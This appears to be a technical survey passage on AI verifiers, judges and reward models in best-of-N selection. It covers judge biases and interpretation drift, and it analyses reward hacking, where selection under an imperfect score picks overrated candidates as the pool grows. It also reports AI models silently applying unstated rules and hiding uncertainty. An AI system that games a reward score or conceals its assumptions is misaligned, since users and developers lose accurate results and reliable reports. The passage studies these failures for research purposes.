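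Votes are evidence too, so a verifier should overrule them only if its verdict is strong enough. Let $\rho(v)$ be the odds that an answer with $v$ votes is right. By Agrawal and colleagues' criterion, a verdict justifies replacing the majority answer, with $v_m$ votes, by a challenger with $v_c$ votes if

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{verdict}\mid\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{verdict}\mid\text{wrong})} > \frac{\rho(v_m)}{\rho(v_c)}$$

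On a GSM8K development set, answers with three votes were right 77.8% of the time, and answers with one vote were right 9.7% of the time. To overturn a 3–1 vote, a verifier must therefore approve right solutions more than 32 times as often as wrong ones. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio on GSM8K was 47.5, while the small models' ratio was only 1.6. In one problem, a girl earned $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. A small model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution in which she was paid for every mowing.

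A strong verifier may also select well because it can solve the problem itself. Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how well GPT-OSS-120B answers the original problems on its own. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) includes this control for multiple-choice questions about videos. The verifier saw the video and either chose among eight answers from the model Qwen3.5-27B or answered without seeing them. On the TempCompass benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 87.2% when choosing, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote. It scored about 88.3% when answering without the candidates, so seeing them did not help.

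The much weaker Phi-3.5-Vision showed the opposite pattern on another benchmark, Video-Holmes. Seeing the candidates raised its score from 32.5% to 51.8%, but a vote over the same candidates reached 58.9%. Where the vote was right about 91% of the time, even the two strongest verifiers did worse than the vote. Beating the vote doesn't show that a verifier is good at comparing candidates.

### Working backwards from the answer

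The verifier in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* is a language model trained to write out the reasoning when given a question and its answer. It scores a candidate, without writing a verdict, by averaging the log-probability it assigns to each token of the candidate's reasoning, given the question and the candidate's own answer. Training also tied this score to correctness by pushing it higher for reasoning that ends in a right answer than for reasoning that ends in a wrong one.

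One test used Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines four numbers to reach a target. Among puzzles whose 32 candidates included both right and wrong ones, a majority vote chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time and the inverse model 3.1%. On GSM8K, the error rate was 24.6% for the majority vote and 23.5% for the inverse model, a difference too small to distinguish from noise with 472 problems. The next table splits these results by whether most of the candidates were right.

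| Problems | Inverse model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, most candidates wrong | 92.9% | 38.8% |
| Countdown, most candidates right | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GSM8K, most candidates wrong | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| GSM8K, most candidates right | 92.7% | 99.7% |

On GSM8K, the inverse model gained about 27 problems where most candidates were wrong and lost about 23 where most were right. Its gain on Countdown was larger, perhaps because a Countdown answer is a whole arithmetic expression, which reveals much of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. But a few lines of code can check a Countdown expression, so that task hardly needs a learned verifier.

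### Length

The same experiments included a selector that always chose the candidate with the shortest reasoning. On Countdown it was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the vote and 56.1% for a random choice. Wrong attempts on Countdown tend to be long because the model keeps trying new combinations. On GSM8K the same selector was right only 69.9% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the vote and 63.8% for a random choice.

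A preference for short reasoning can therefore predict correctness well on one task and poorly on another. A verifier that learned this preference from Countdown would seem accurate until someone used it on different problems. The inverse model beat the shortest-reasoning rule on both tasks, so it did not rely on length alone.

The relation between a judge's verdict and a solution's length also varies. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, a solution that GPT-OSS-120B called flawed was longer than one it called sound with probability 0.58 on GSM8K, 0.59 on MATH-500 and 0.42 on JEEBench, where 0.5 would mean no relation. These figures don't separate a preference about length from real errors in longer solutions. AI judges are more often criticized for giving higher marks to longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, which *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*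 (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists among their known biases. The relation with length has no consistent direction in process reward models either.

### Confirming a known answer

A judge that can solve a problem may check the final answer and pay little attention to the argument. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning without changing the final answer. They either removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or substituted a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

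Every model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of sound solutions, and marked down at least 97.4% of solutions with a wrong answer. When the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, GPT-5 detected the flaw in only 51.6% of cases. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%.

In a separate test, 195 people solved 80.8% of a set of school problems and noticed the flaw in 74.5% of damaged solutions. The models' test also included harder problems, so their results are not directly comparable with people's. Both groups did poorly on solutions with a deleted step, where people were close to chance. How many steps a solution can leave to the reader is partly a convention, so some of these errors may reflect a different standard of completeness, although the instructions told graders to treat missing steps as flaws.

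In their written reasoning, the models often solved the problem first and then confirmed that the answer matched. Sun and colleagues found more direct evidence in four open-weight models that the answer itself influenced the judgement of the reasoning. When they replaced the internal activations produced by a valid final answer with those from an invalid one, the verdict flipped at substantial rates.

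One of Sun and colleagues' examples is ambiguous. Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. A pompous solution appeals to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and gives 20 trucks. It describes 20 as the number which, when doubled for the cars, completes the set of 60, which is the equation in words. GPT-6 Astra awarded full marks. Sun and colleagues fault the model for crediting an equation that the solution never states, but a lenient grader could reasonably accept the verbal version.

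This bias is harmless when the user needs only the final number, but not when the reasoning also matters, as in a proof or a worked example for students, because a judge may give a flawed solution the same mark as a sound one. Process reward models also failed on many of the damaged solutions.

### Position in a list

*Selecting or Solving?* tested whether video verifiers favour the first option, A, in multiple-choice questions. It subtracted the share of questions on which A is right from the share on which a verifier picked A. Across ten verifier configurations, this difference fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.954, but one weak model, Phi-3.5-Vision, accounts for most of the pattern. Among the more capable verifiers, accuracy and the preference for A showed no clear relation.

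The clearest case is EgoSchema, where each question has five options and E is correct slightly more often than the others. Phi-3.5-Vision picked A more often than A was correct, by 4.4 percentage points when given 16 frames of each video and by 8.0 points when given 48. It picked E for 13.4% of questions, although E was correct for 23.4%. Every capable verifier picked A at a rate within 1.4 points of how often A was correct.

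Even within Phi-3.5-Vision, the bias toward A depended on the form of the reply. Sometimes the model wrote "Answer:" and a letter, as the prompt requested, and sometimes it wrote only a letter. Replies in the requested form showed no significant excess of A in any of ten tests, while bare letters showed a significant excess, of 6.7 to 32.4 points, in all eight tests where they occurred. The model may have used bare letters on different kinds of question, but on EgoSchema with 16 frames the two forms were almost equally accurate, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the bias there.

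One position effect persisted even in the most capable verifiers, which chose the last option less often than it was correct. Shuffling the options and asking again would expose position effects, but it requires another call to the verifier.

### A judge's own answers

A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so Yang and colleagues compared answers of about equal quality. Twenty language models answered 100 everyday questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equal ones by other models. It saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times.

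As a baseline, each judge also compared pairs of answers by other models, one of which the researchers designated as the target. Self-preference is the rate at which the judge chose its own answer minus the rate at which it chose the target.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the target | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
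| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | About 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the twenty models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant difference. More capable models were not reliably less biased.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general preferences about style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. If a judge always prefers bulleted lists and usually writes them, it will often choose its own answers for that reason. But in pairs by other models, the target is as likely to be the answer without a list as the one with it, so the baseline stays near 50% whatever style the judge prefers. The baseline mainly reflects how often the judge gives the same verdict when the answers are shown in both orders. The difference therefore includes both the judge's preference for its own work and its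 preference for any answer written in a similar style.

The same reasoning explains the result for Llama-3.2-3B, which chose the target in 0.7% of pairs. A judge that ignored order would choose it about half the time. Llama-3.2-3B presumably changed its verdict almost every time the answers swapped places, so its near-zero score does not show that it is fair.

One common explanation for self-preference is familiarity. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a model gives its own writing a higher mark because that writing is highly probable under the model. The other common explanation is recognition. Mahbub and Feng report in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that advanced judges can tell their own answers from others' without labels. They found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the bias and that a full paraphrase could reverse it. Both explanations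 fit the synonym result, since new words make a text less probable and harder to recognise. Neither alone predicts the result for the nine models that favoured other models' answers.

A judge's self-preference can extend to related models. Tech Times describes "preference leakage", in which a judge favours a model trained on text from the judge itself, a version of it or another model in its family. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) likewise found that self-preference depends on the judge's later training data as well as on the style of the answers.

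In ordinary best-of-N, one generator writes every candidate, so a verifier's preference for that generator's writing raises all the scores and may have little effect on which candidate is chosen. The preference matters more when candidates come from several models, or when a judge compares rival systems on a leaderboard. When a model selects among its own answers, shared mistakes are a bigger problem than this preference, as the small models in Agrawal and colleagues' study illustrate. On TempCompass, Qwen3.5-27B chose the most common of its own answers 95.1% of the time, so its selection added little beyond a simple vote.

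### When several solutions are defensible

All of these tests have a right answer or a measure of quality. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, also studied problems in which the right solution depends on the standard applied. In one, members of two groups rank each other, with ties allowed, and the solver must pair them across groups. A matching is weakly stable if no two participants strictly prefer each other to their assigned partners. Strong stability also rules out pairs in which one participant would gain by switching to the other, who would be no worse off. Super stability also rules out pairs in which neither would be worse off by switching to the other.

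GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B chose from menus of four or five solutions. Each menu included one or two corrupted solutions, and the rest were sound but satisfied different standards. When the prompt named a standard, the models often chose wrongly, and nearly all of their wrong choices met a weaker version of that standard, such as weak stability instead of strong stability. A model that checked only some of the standard's conditions would make this mistake, because the weaker solution satisfies many of them.

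Other prompts named no standard and asked which solution the model preferred. Hosseini and colleagues used AI judges to identify the standard each model's reasoning seemed to aim for, then checked whether the chosen solution met it. The solution often didn't, especially when the rankings had ties or gaps. A selector's choice may therefore not match the interpretation of the task in its explanation.

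The models also applied a rule they hadn't been given when the instructions left a choice open. Suppose someone ranks four dishes from best to worst as A, B, C and D. The ranking doesn't settle whether they would prefer A and D together or B and C together. In cases like this, the four models nearly always chose the pair with the highest-ranked dish. They even chose one high-ranked item over a bundle of more than twenty lower-ranked ones.

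The models applied this rule without mentioning it in between 70% and 100% of their replies, and called it an assumption in at most 17%. When they could write and run code, they put the rule into their programs. Every answer to these comparisons was still wrong, because none reported that the ranking did not settle them. If several AI judges choosing among solutions share one unstated rule, their agreement is little evidence of what the user wanted.

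### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the base model remains after training on comparisons in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply, which finds the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens without sampling.

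Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To summarise the rankings, they used an established list of words about agency, meaning individual goals and abilities (such as "success"), and communion, meaning relationships with others (such as "love").

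On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on questions about the worst thing, which suggests that the models respond to what the words mean and not only to how common they are. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. For two normal distributions that far apart, a random draw from the higher one exceeds one from the lower about 61% of the time.

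Llama-based models favored agency words only in comparison with Gemma-based models. On average, their ten top-scoring tokens included more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3), while those of Gemma-based models included 5 communion words and no agency words. A second word list gave mixed results. Compared with Llama-based models, Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as the best thing and lower as the worst. They also ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher as the best thing, but not lower as the worst, so those rankings are weaker evidence of a value.

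The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models give to these words, both before and after instruction training. To compare the models further, Christian and colleagues used a result about training with a reward. Such training aims for a model that gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

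Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability under the base model, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect their order. We can use this formula with almost any two models to find the reward that would turn the first into the second. This implicit reward describes the difference between them, even if nobody trained either model that way.

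The logarithm can be very large for tokens that neither model would ever use. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. If the first model gives a token probability $p$ and the second gives it $q$, the token scores

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

For example, a token that rises from 2% to 30% scores about 0.43. One that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a larger log ratio but scores almost nothing.

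Christian and colleagues ranked more than 85,000 tokens by the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. "Freedom" ranked first, and "Love" ranked second from last, above only a formatting mark. They repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size.

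### How much preference data removes the difference?

The ten public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons and training settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the start of training and narrowed until about a third of the way through, but it never closed.

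They then trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but offsetting it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models from another research group still differed clearly from each other after more than 630,000, but their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may preserve its values too. Christian and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so full training might remove more of the difference.

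These experiments show that the base model can influence a reward model's scores, but they used one-word replies, so they don't show how the reward model would rank long chains of reasoning. Christian and colleagues cite earlier tests in which replies of two and nine tokens gave similar patterns, but such short replies are still very different from a proof or a software patch. A reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" may have no similar preference between two correct programs.

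### Labellers, data and prompts

For agency and communion, the choice of dataset mattered little. Skywork and Unified Feedback share no comparisons, yet reward models trained on them had similar gaps after accounting for the amount of data. The people or models that labelled the comparisons may still have had an influence, since both groups may have had similar preferences.

Labellers' tastes are hard to distinguish from accidental correlations, because the reward model receives only a record of which answer won. If the longer answer usually won, the labellers may have liked long answers, or the longer answers may have been better. In Countdown, a computer with no preference about length can label solutions as right or wrong, and short reasoning would still win most comparisons because it is more often correct. To separate the two causes, a developer could change an answer's length while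 keeping its content, then ask the same labellers to compare it again.

An AI judge's preferences also depend on its prompt. Hosseini and colleagues asked a model whether an item was among someone's top $k$ choices when the item was tied for $k$th place. This is similar to asking which scores are the three highest when some are equal. In one prompt, they let the model answer "uncertain". In another, they had it list the top choices before answering yes or no.

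| Model | Answered "uncertain" when allowed | Answered "yes" when it had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |

The second prompt hid nearly all of the uncertainty that three of the models had expressed under the first. But giving models a way to express uncertainty can also cause errors. In another test, the models received 150 comparisons among 100 items and had to say which of two items ranked higher. When the comparisons did not determine the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never said so in a free reply, but always did when "not enough information" was one of the options. When the comparisons did determine the answer, the same option reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33%. Anyone who adds such an option to a judge's prompt should also test the prompt on questions that have an answer.

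## What happens to the chosen reading as search grows?

A selector can return a reading only if at least one candidate follows it. Drawing more candidates makes rare readings more likely to appear, so users can receive a different reading even though the generator and selector stay the same. Interpretation drift is a change in the reading that the chosen output follows as a system compares more candidates or searches deeper. Its speed depends on how much the selector's preference for one reading affects the score, compared with other factors.

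### A reading that the selector always prefers

Suppose 5% of a generator's programs for the three-highest-scores task drop repeated values, and the selector scores every such program above every program that keeps them. It then returns a program that drops repeats whenever the pool contains one. If a share $p$ of candidates follows the preferred reading, a pool of N independent candidates contains none of them with probability $(1-p)^N$. The preferred reading therefore wins with probability

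$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For $p$ = 5%, this is 5% with one candidate, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. A developer who tested single samples from the generator would conclude that its programs keep repeats, but almost every user of a system with 64 candidates would get a program that drops them.

No selector can return a reading more often than this. More samples don't help if the generator never produces the reading, which may have happened with the scrolling text display described earlier.

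### A reading with a small advantage

A score usually depends on many things besides the reading, such as the length of a program or the clarity of its comments. Suppose the scores within each reading follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the preferred reading's average score is higher by a bonus $d$. With $d$ = 0.5, a random program that follows the preferred reading outscores a random program that follows the other one about 64% of the time.

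Let $t$ be the winning score. A candidate that follows the preferred reading scores $t$ with probability density $\varphi(t-d)$, and any other candidate does so with density $\varphi(t)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal curve. The chance that the remaining N − 1 candidates all score below $t$ is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. The odds that the winner follows the preferred reading are therefore

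$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\varphi(t-d)}{\varphi(t)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\,dt-d^2/2}$$

With 64 candidates and $d$ = 0.5, the winning score is typically about 2.4. The exponential is then about 2.9, which raises the odds from 1:19 to roughly 3:19. Averaging over all possible winning scores gives the preferred reading a 13.5% chance.

| Candidates | Always preferred | Bonus of 2 | Bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
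| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 37.8% | 10.6% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 67.5% | 13.5% |

With a bonus of 0.5, 1,024 candidates raise the share to only about 20%, and reaching 50% would take around a billion.

The results differ so much because a selector with an absolute preference needs only one suitable candidate. With a small bonus, that candidate must also outscore about 60 others, any of which may score unusually high for other reasons. More sampling gives both readings more chances at a high score, but the ratio stays at 19 to 1. The odds change only because the winning score rises, and for normally distributed scores it rises slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$.

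### Why the extreme scores matter

The normal distribution is an assumption, and other distributions give different results. Best-of-N selects from the highest scores, so the result depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses scores of the form $S = R + \varepsilon$, where $R$ is a candidate's true quality and $\varepsilon$ is an independent error. Its theorem holds for any bounded $R$, so it also applies to readings if we set $R$ to $d$ for candidates that follow the preferred reading and 0 for the others.

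If the errors are normal, the preferred reading's share keeps growing towards 100%, however slowly. Laplace errors have tails that shrink exponentially, so the odds ratio stops changing once the winning score is high enough. With a standard deviation of 1 and a bonus of 0.5, a preferred reading that starts at 5% levels off at about 9.6%. If the errors have even heavier tails, an extreme score almost always comes from a large error and depends little on the reading. The share may rise at first, but it eventually returns to 5%.

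Gui and colleagues also prove that a difference in spread can matter more than a difference in averages. Suppose both readings have the same average score, but the rarer one's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. With 64 candidates, the rarer reading wins about 19% of the time, more than it would with equal spread and a bonus of 0.5. A developer who compared only the average scores would miss this preference. It could arise if a reward model saw few examples of a reading in training and scores it erratically.

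### How far best-of-N can move from the generator

Researchers often measure how much selection changes a generator's behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the generator produces output $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and the whole system returns it with probability $\pi(y)$, the divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ over the outputs that the system returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, give the standard bound for best-of-N, which they credit to Beirami and colleagues:

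$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With natural logarithms, the bound is 1.84 for 16 candidates and 3.17 for 64. It grows slowly, but it limits only the total change in the distribution of outputs. It sets no separate limit on how much any particular property, such as the reading, can change.

Raising one reading's share from 5% to 100% requires a divergence of only $\log 20$, about 3.00, so the bound for 64 candidates allows a complete change of reading. When there are very many possible outputs and no tied scores, the actual divergence is close to the bound whatever the selector prefers. The selector with an absolute preference and the one with a bonus of 0.5 would then both have a divergence of about 3.17, although the first returns the rarer reading 96% of the time and the second 13.5%. With the small bonus, most of the divergence comes from other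 properties that raise the score.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly argues that a large move away from the generator may do no harm if the score remains accurate there, while a small move can concentrate on a scoring error that already affects common outputs.

### Lost quality and changed readings

Most studies of larger searches measure lost quality and don't record which reading the chosen output follows. Interpretation drift in real systems is therefore partly inferred from the arithmetic of selection and from evidence that selectors have preferences unrelated to correctness. The reading can also change without any loss of quality, since two tied candidates may both be correct under their own readings.

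The studies of quality are still relevant because they show how extra search affects a property that the score tracks imperfectly. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or falls. In a paper on robot control, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the evidence for this in best-of-N selection to work first released in 2022 by Gao and colleagues, who found that when an imperfect reward model chooses the answer, the true quality of that answer first rises and then falls as the number of candidates, N, grows.

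Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, attribute this to the winner's curse. When bidders in an auction each estimate an item's value, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it. Similarly, the candidate with the highest score tends to be one the reward model overrated, and a larger pool contains more extreme overestimates. The paper defines the hacking threshold as the point beyond which true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

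A decline is only one of four patterns in their analysis. Quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and rise later. Their theorem states that the curve turns at most once for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Gui and colleagues derive the condition it needs from an exact formula for the average quality of the chosen answer:

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

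Here $u$ is a candidate's position in the ranking of scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of candidates at that position. The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ gives the distribution of the winner's position. With 64 candidates, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. If quality falls within that 1%, best-of-N will choose worse candidates, but average accuracy on a test would barely change. Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ cannot have more turning points than $Q$. If $Q$ has a single peak, $V$ therefore has at most one, but a more irregular $Q$ can give $V$ several turning points.

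In experiments by Gui and colleagues, accuracy declined less often than the theory might suggest. They generated 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500 and had four reward models score them. When the reward models received both question and answer, accuracy did not show a statistically supported decline as candidates were added. When one of the models, Tulu, received only the answers on MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6.0 points lower at 256. When Gui and colleagues instead kept a place for the question in the input but masked its text, the decline was under one point and no longer statistically supported, so missing information alone does not explain the larger decline.

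In public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. Declines could still appear with more than 32 answers, but these results are evidence against the idea that more search always leads to reward hacking at the pool sizes people commonly use.

### Robots that search with a faulty simulator

Khattar and colleagues studied selection with a different kind of score. Their generator was a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. At each planning step it proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicted each outcome. The selector gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The researchers then put errors into the simulator, either by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond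 too strongly or too weakly. They ran 60 cases ten times each.

| Cases | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, faulty simulators | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| All 60, accurate simulator | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

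On average, search helped even with a faulty simulator, though less than with an accurate one. The researchers selected the last two rows because they show stronger reward hacking, and the banana figures come from only ten episodes at each N. Still, the banana case is the closest in the study to a change of reading. The robot completed the task in every episode but broke a safety constraint twice as often, which a measure of completion alone would have missed. However, the constraint was part of the task, so the violations were errors rather than a second permitted reading.

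Putting safety strictly first did not solve the problem. When the selector considered only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe, unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A larger pool contained more dangerous movements that the simulator wrongly rated as safe, and no rule based on the same predictions could remove them.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N reduces the influence of the single highest score by choosing at random, with better odds for higher scores. It selects candidate $i$, with score $r_i$, with probability

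$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

Soft best-of-N gives every candidate the same chance of being chosen at $\lambda = 0$ and approaches plain best-of-N as $\lambda$ grows. If two candidates score 0.50 and 0.40, plain best-of-N always returns the first, while soft best-of-N with $\lambda = 10$ returns it 73% of the time.

This also limits interpretation drift. In the example with normal scores, if $\lambda$ stays fixed while N grows, the odds of the preferred reading approach $e^{\lambda d}$ times their original value and then stop changing. With $\lambda = 1$ and a bonus of 0.5, the 5% reading levels off at about 8%. For scores between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues prove a matching limit on the total change:

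$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \log \frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-\lambda}}$$

However large N becomes, the right-hand side never exceeds $\lambda$. For plain best-of-N, by contrast, the bound keeps growing with N.

Khattar and colleagues tried four settings of soft best-of-N with 75 candidates. When the simulated arm was too weak, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. When the arm was too responsive, a different setting raised it from 47.8% to 52.2%. With noisy object positions, the gain was only about one percentage point. These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers compared the settings on the same cases they reported results for. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of searching.

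Someone therefore has to choose how soft the selection should be. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the best number of candidates or the best $\lambda$ from examples that have both a learned score and a measure of true quality. This works for hidden errors if a developer can get reliable labels, but when two readings fit the evidence equally well, the labels don't exist until someone decides which reading counts as correct.

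### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic scoring keeps the rule of choosing the highest score but lowers the scores that seem least reliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

where $\alpha$ estimates how unfamiliar answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary answers from the generator. The network predicts well for answers like those in its training data and badly for unusual ones, so its squared error can serve as $\alpha$.

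The method was tested on answers by a small Llama model. The table gives accuracy at the best value of N, the number of candidates, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

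The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K, the only one of the three sets that supplied training problems for the small network. On the other two sets, choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model was clearly poor at those tasks, so the results are stronger evidence about protecting a system from a weak selector than about improving a good one.

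A preference for familiar answers would probably also penalize rare readings. If the generator follows one reading in 95% of its answers, answers that follow the other may look unfamiliar and score lower. That would counteract a reward model's accidental preference for the rare reading, but it would also make a user who meant that reading less likely to get it.

### The case for plain best-of-N

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that these problems do not make best-of-N a bad method. Huang and colleagues had earlier found it suboptimal and recommended a more complicated rule. They measured the average true reward of the chosen answer and assumed that the reward model's scores were close to the true rewards. Sriraman and Block object that most reward models learn from comparisons, so only the order of their scores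 has a clear meaning. Doubling every score, for example, would change the squared error but not which answer best-of-N chooses.

They measure success by the win rate, which is the probability that the chosen answer is better than a fresh answer from the generator, counting ties as half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it orders two typical answers wrongly. Under these definitions, they prove that plain best-of-N performs as well as possible if N is well chosen. The more complicated rule can do much worse.

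The proof does not rule out reward hacking when N is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that penalises raising an answer's probability to more than $M$ times its original value, and they prove that its performance does not decay as N grows. If $M$ were a hard limit, it would also restrict drift. A reading that started with a 5% share could not exceed $5M$%, or 20% for $M = 4$.

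The result assumes a single true ranking of the answers. But if two users make the same request, and one wants repeats kept while the other wants them dropped, they would rank the two programs in opposite orders. Best-of-N could be optimal for one user, or for the average over all users, and still return the wrong reading to many people.

### Discarding a reading before any answer is complete

The arithmetic so far assumes the selector compares finished answers. Beam search instead ranks partial solutions after each step and continues only the best few.

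In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared this search with ordinary repeated sampling, using two verifiers, a process reward model and a value function. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one complete solution is right. The table gives the advantage of search in percentage points of coverage, for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH problems of increasing difficulty.

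| Verifier | Complete solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Value function | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

Search helped when the system produced only one complete solution, but when it produced 32, search found a correct solution to fewer problems than repeated sampling did. The losses were usually larger on harder problems, and they grew when the verifier had not trained on problems of the same difficulty. Counting a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is correct favours variety, but a user receives only one answer, so these figures overstate the harm to a system that has no good way to choose among the solutions. The models are also old by current standards.

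In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the value function, depending on the model and the problems, the system had generated partial solutions that could still lead to a right answer but had discarded them all at some step. Increasing the number of candidates at the first step didn't help much, because the verifier often failed to rank any of the good ones highly enough.

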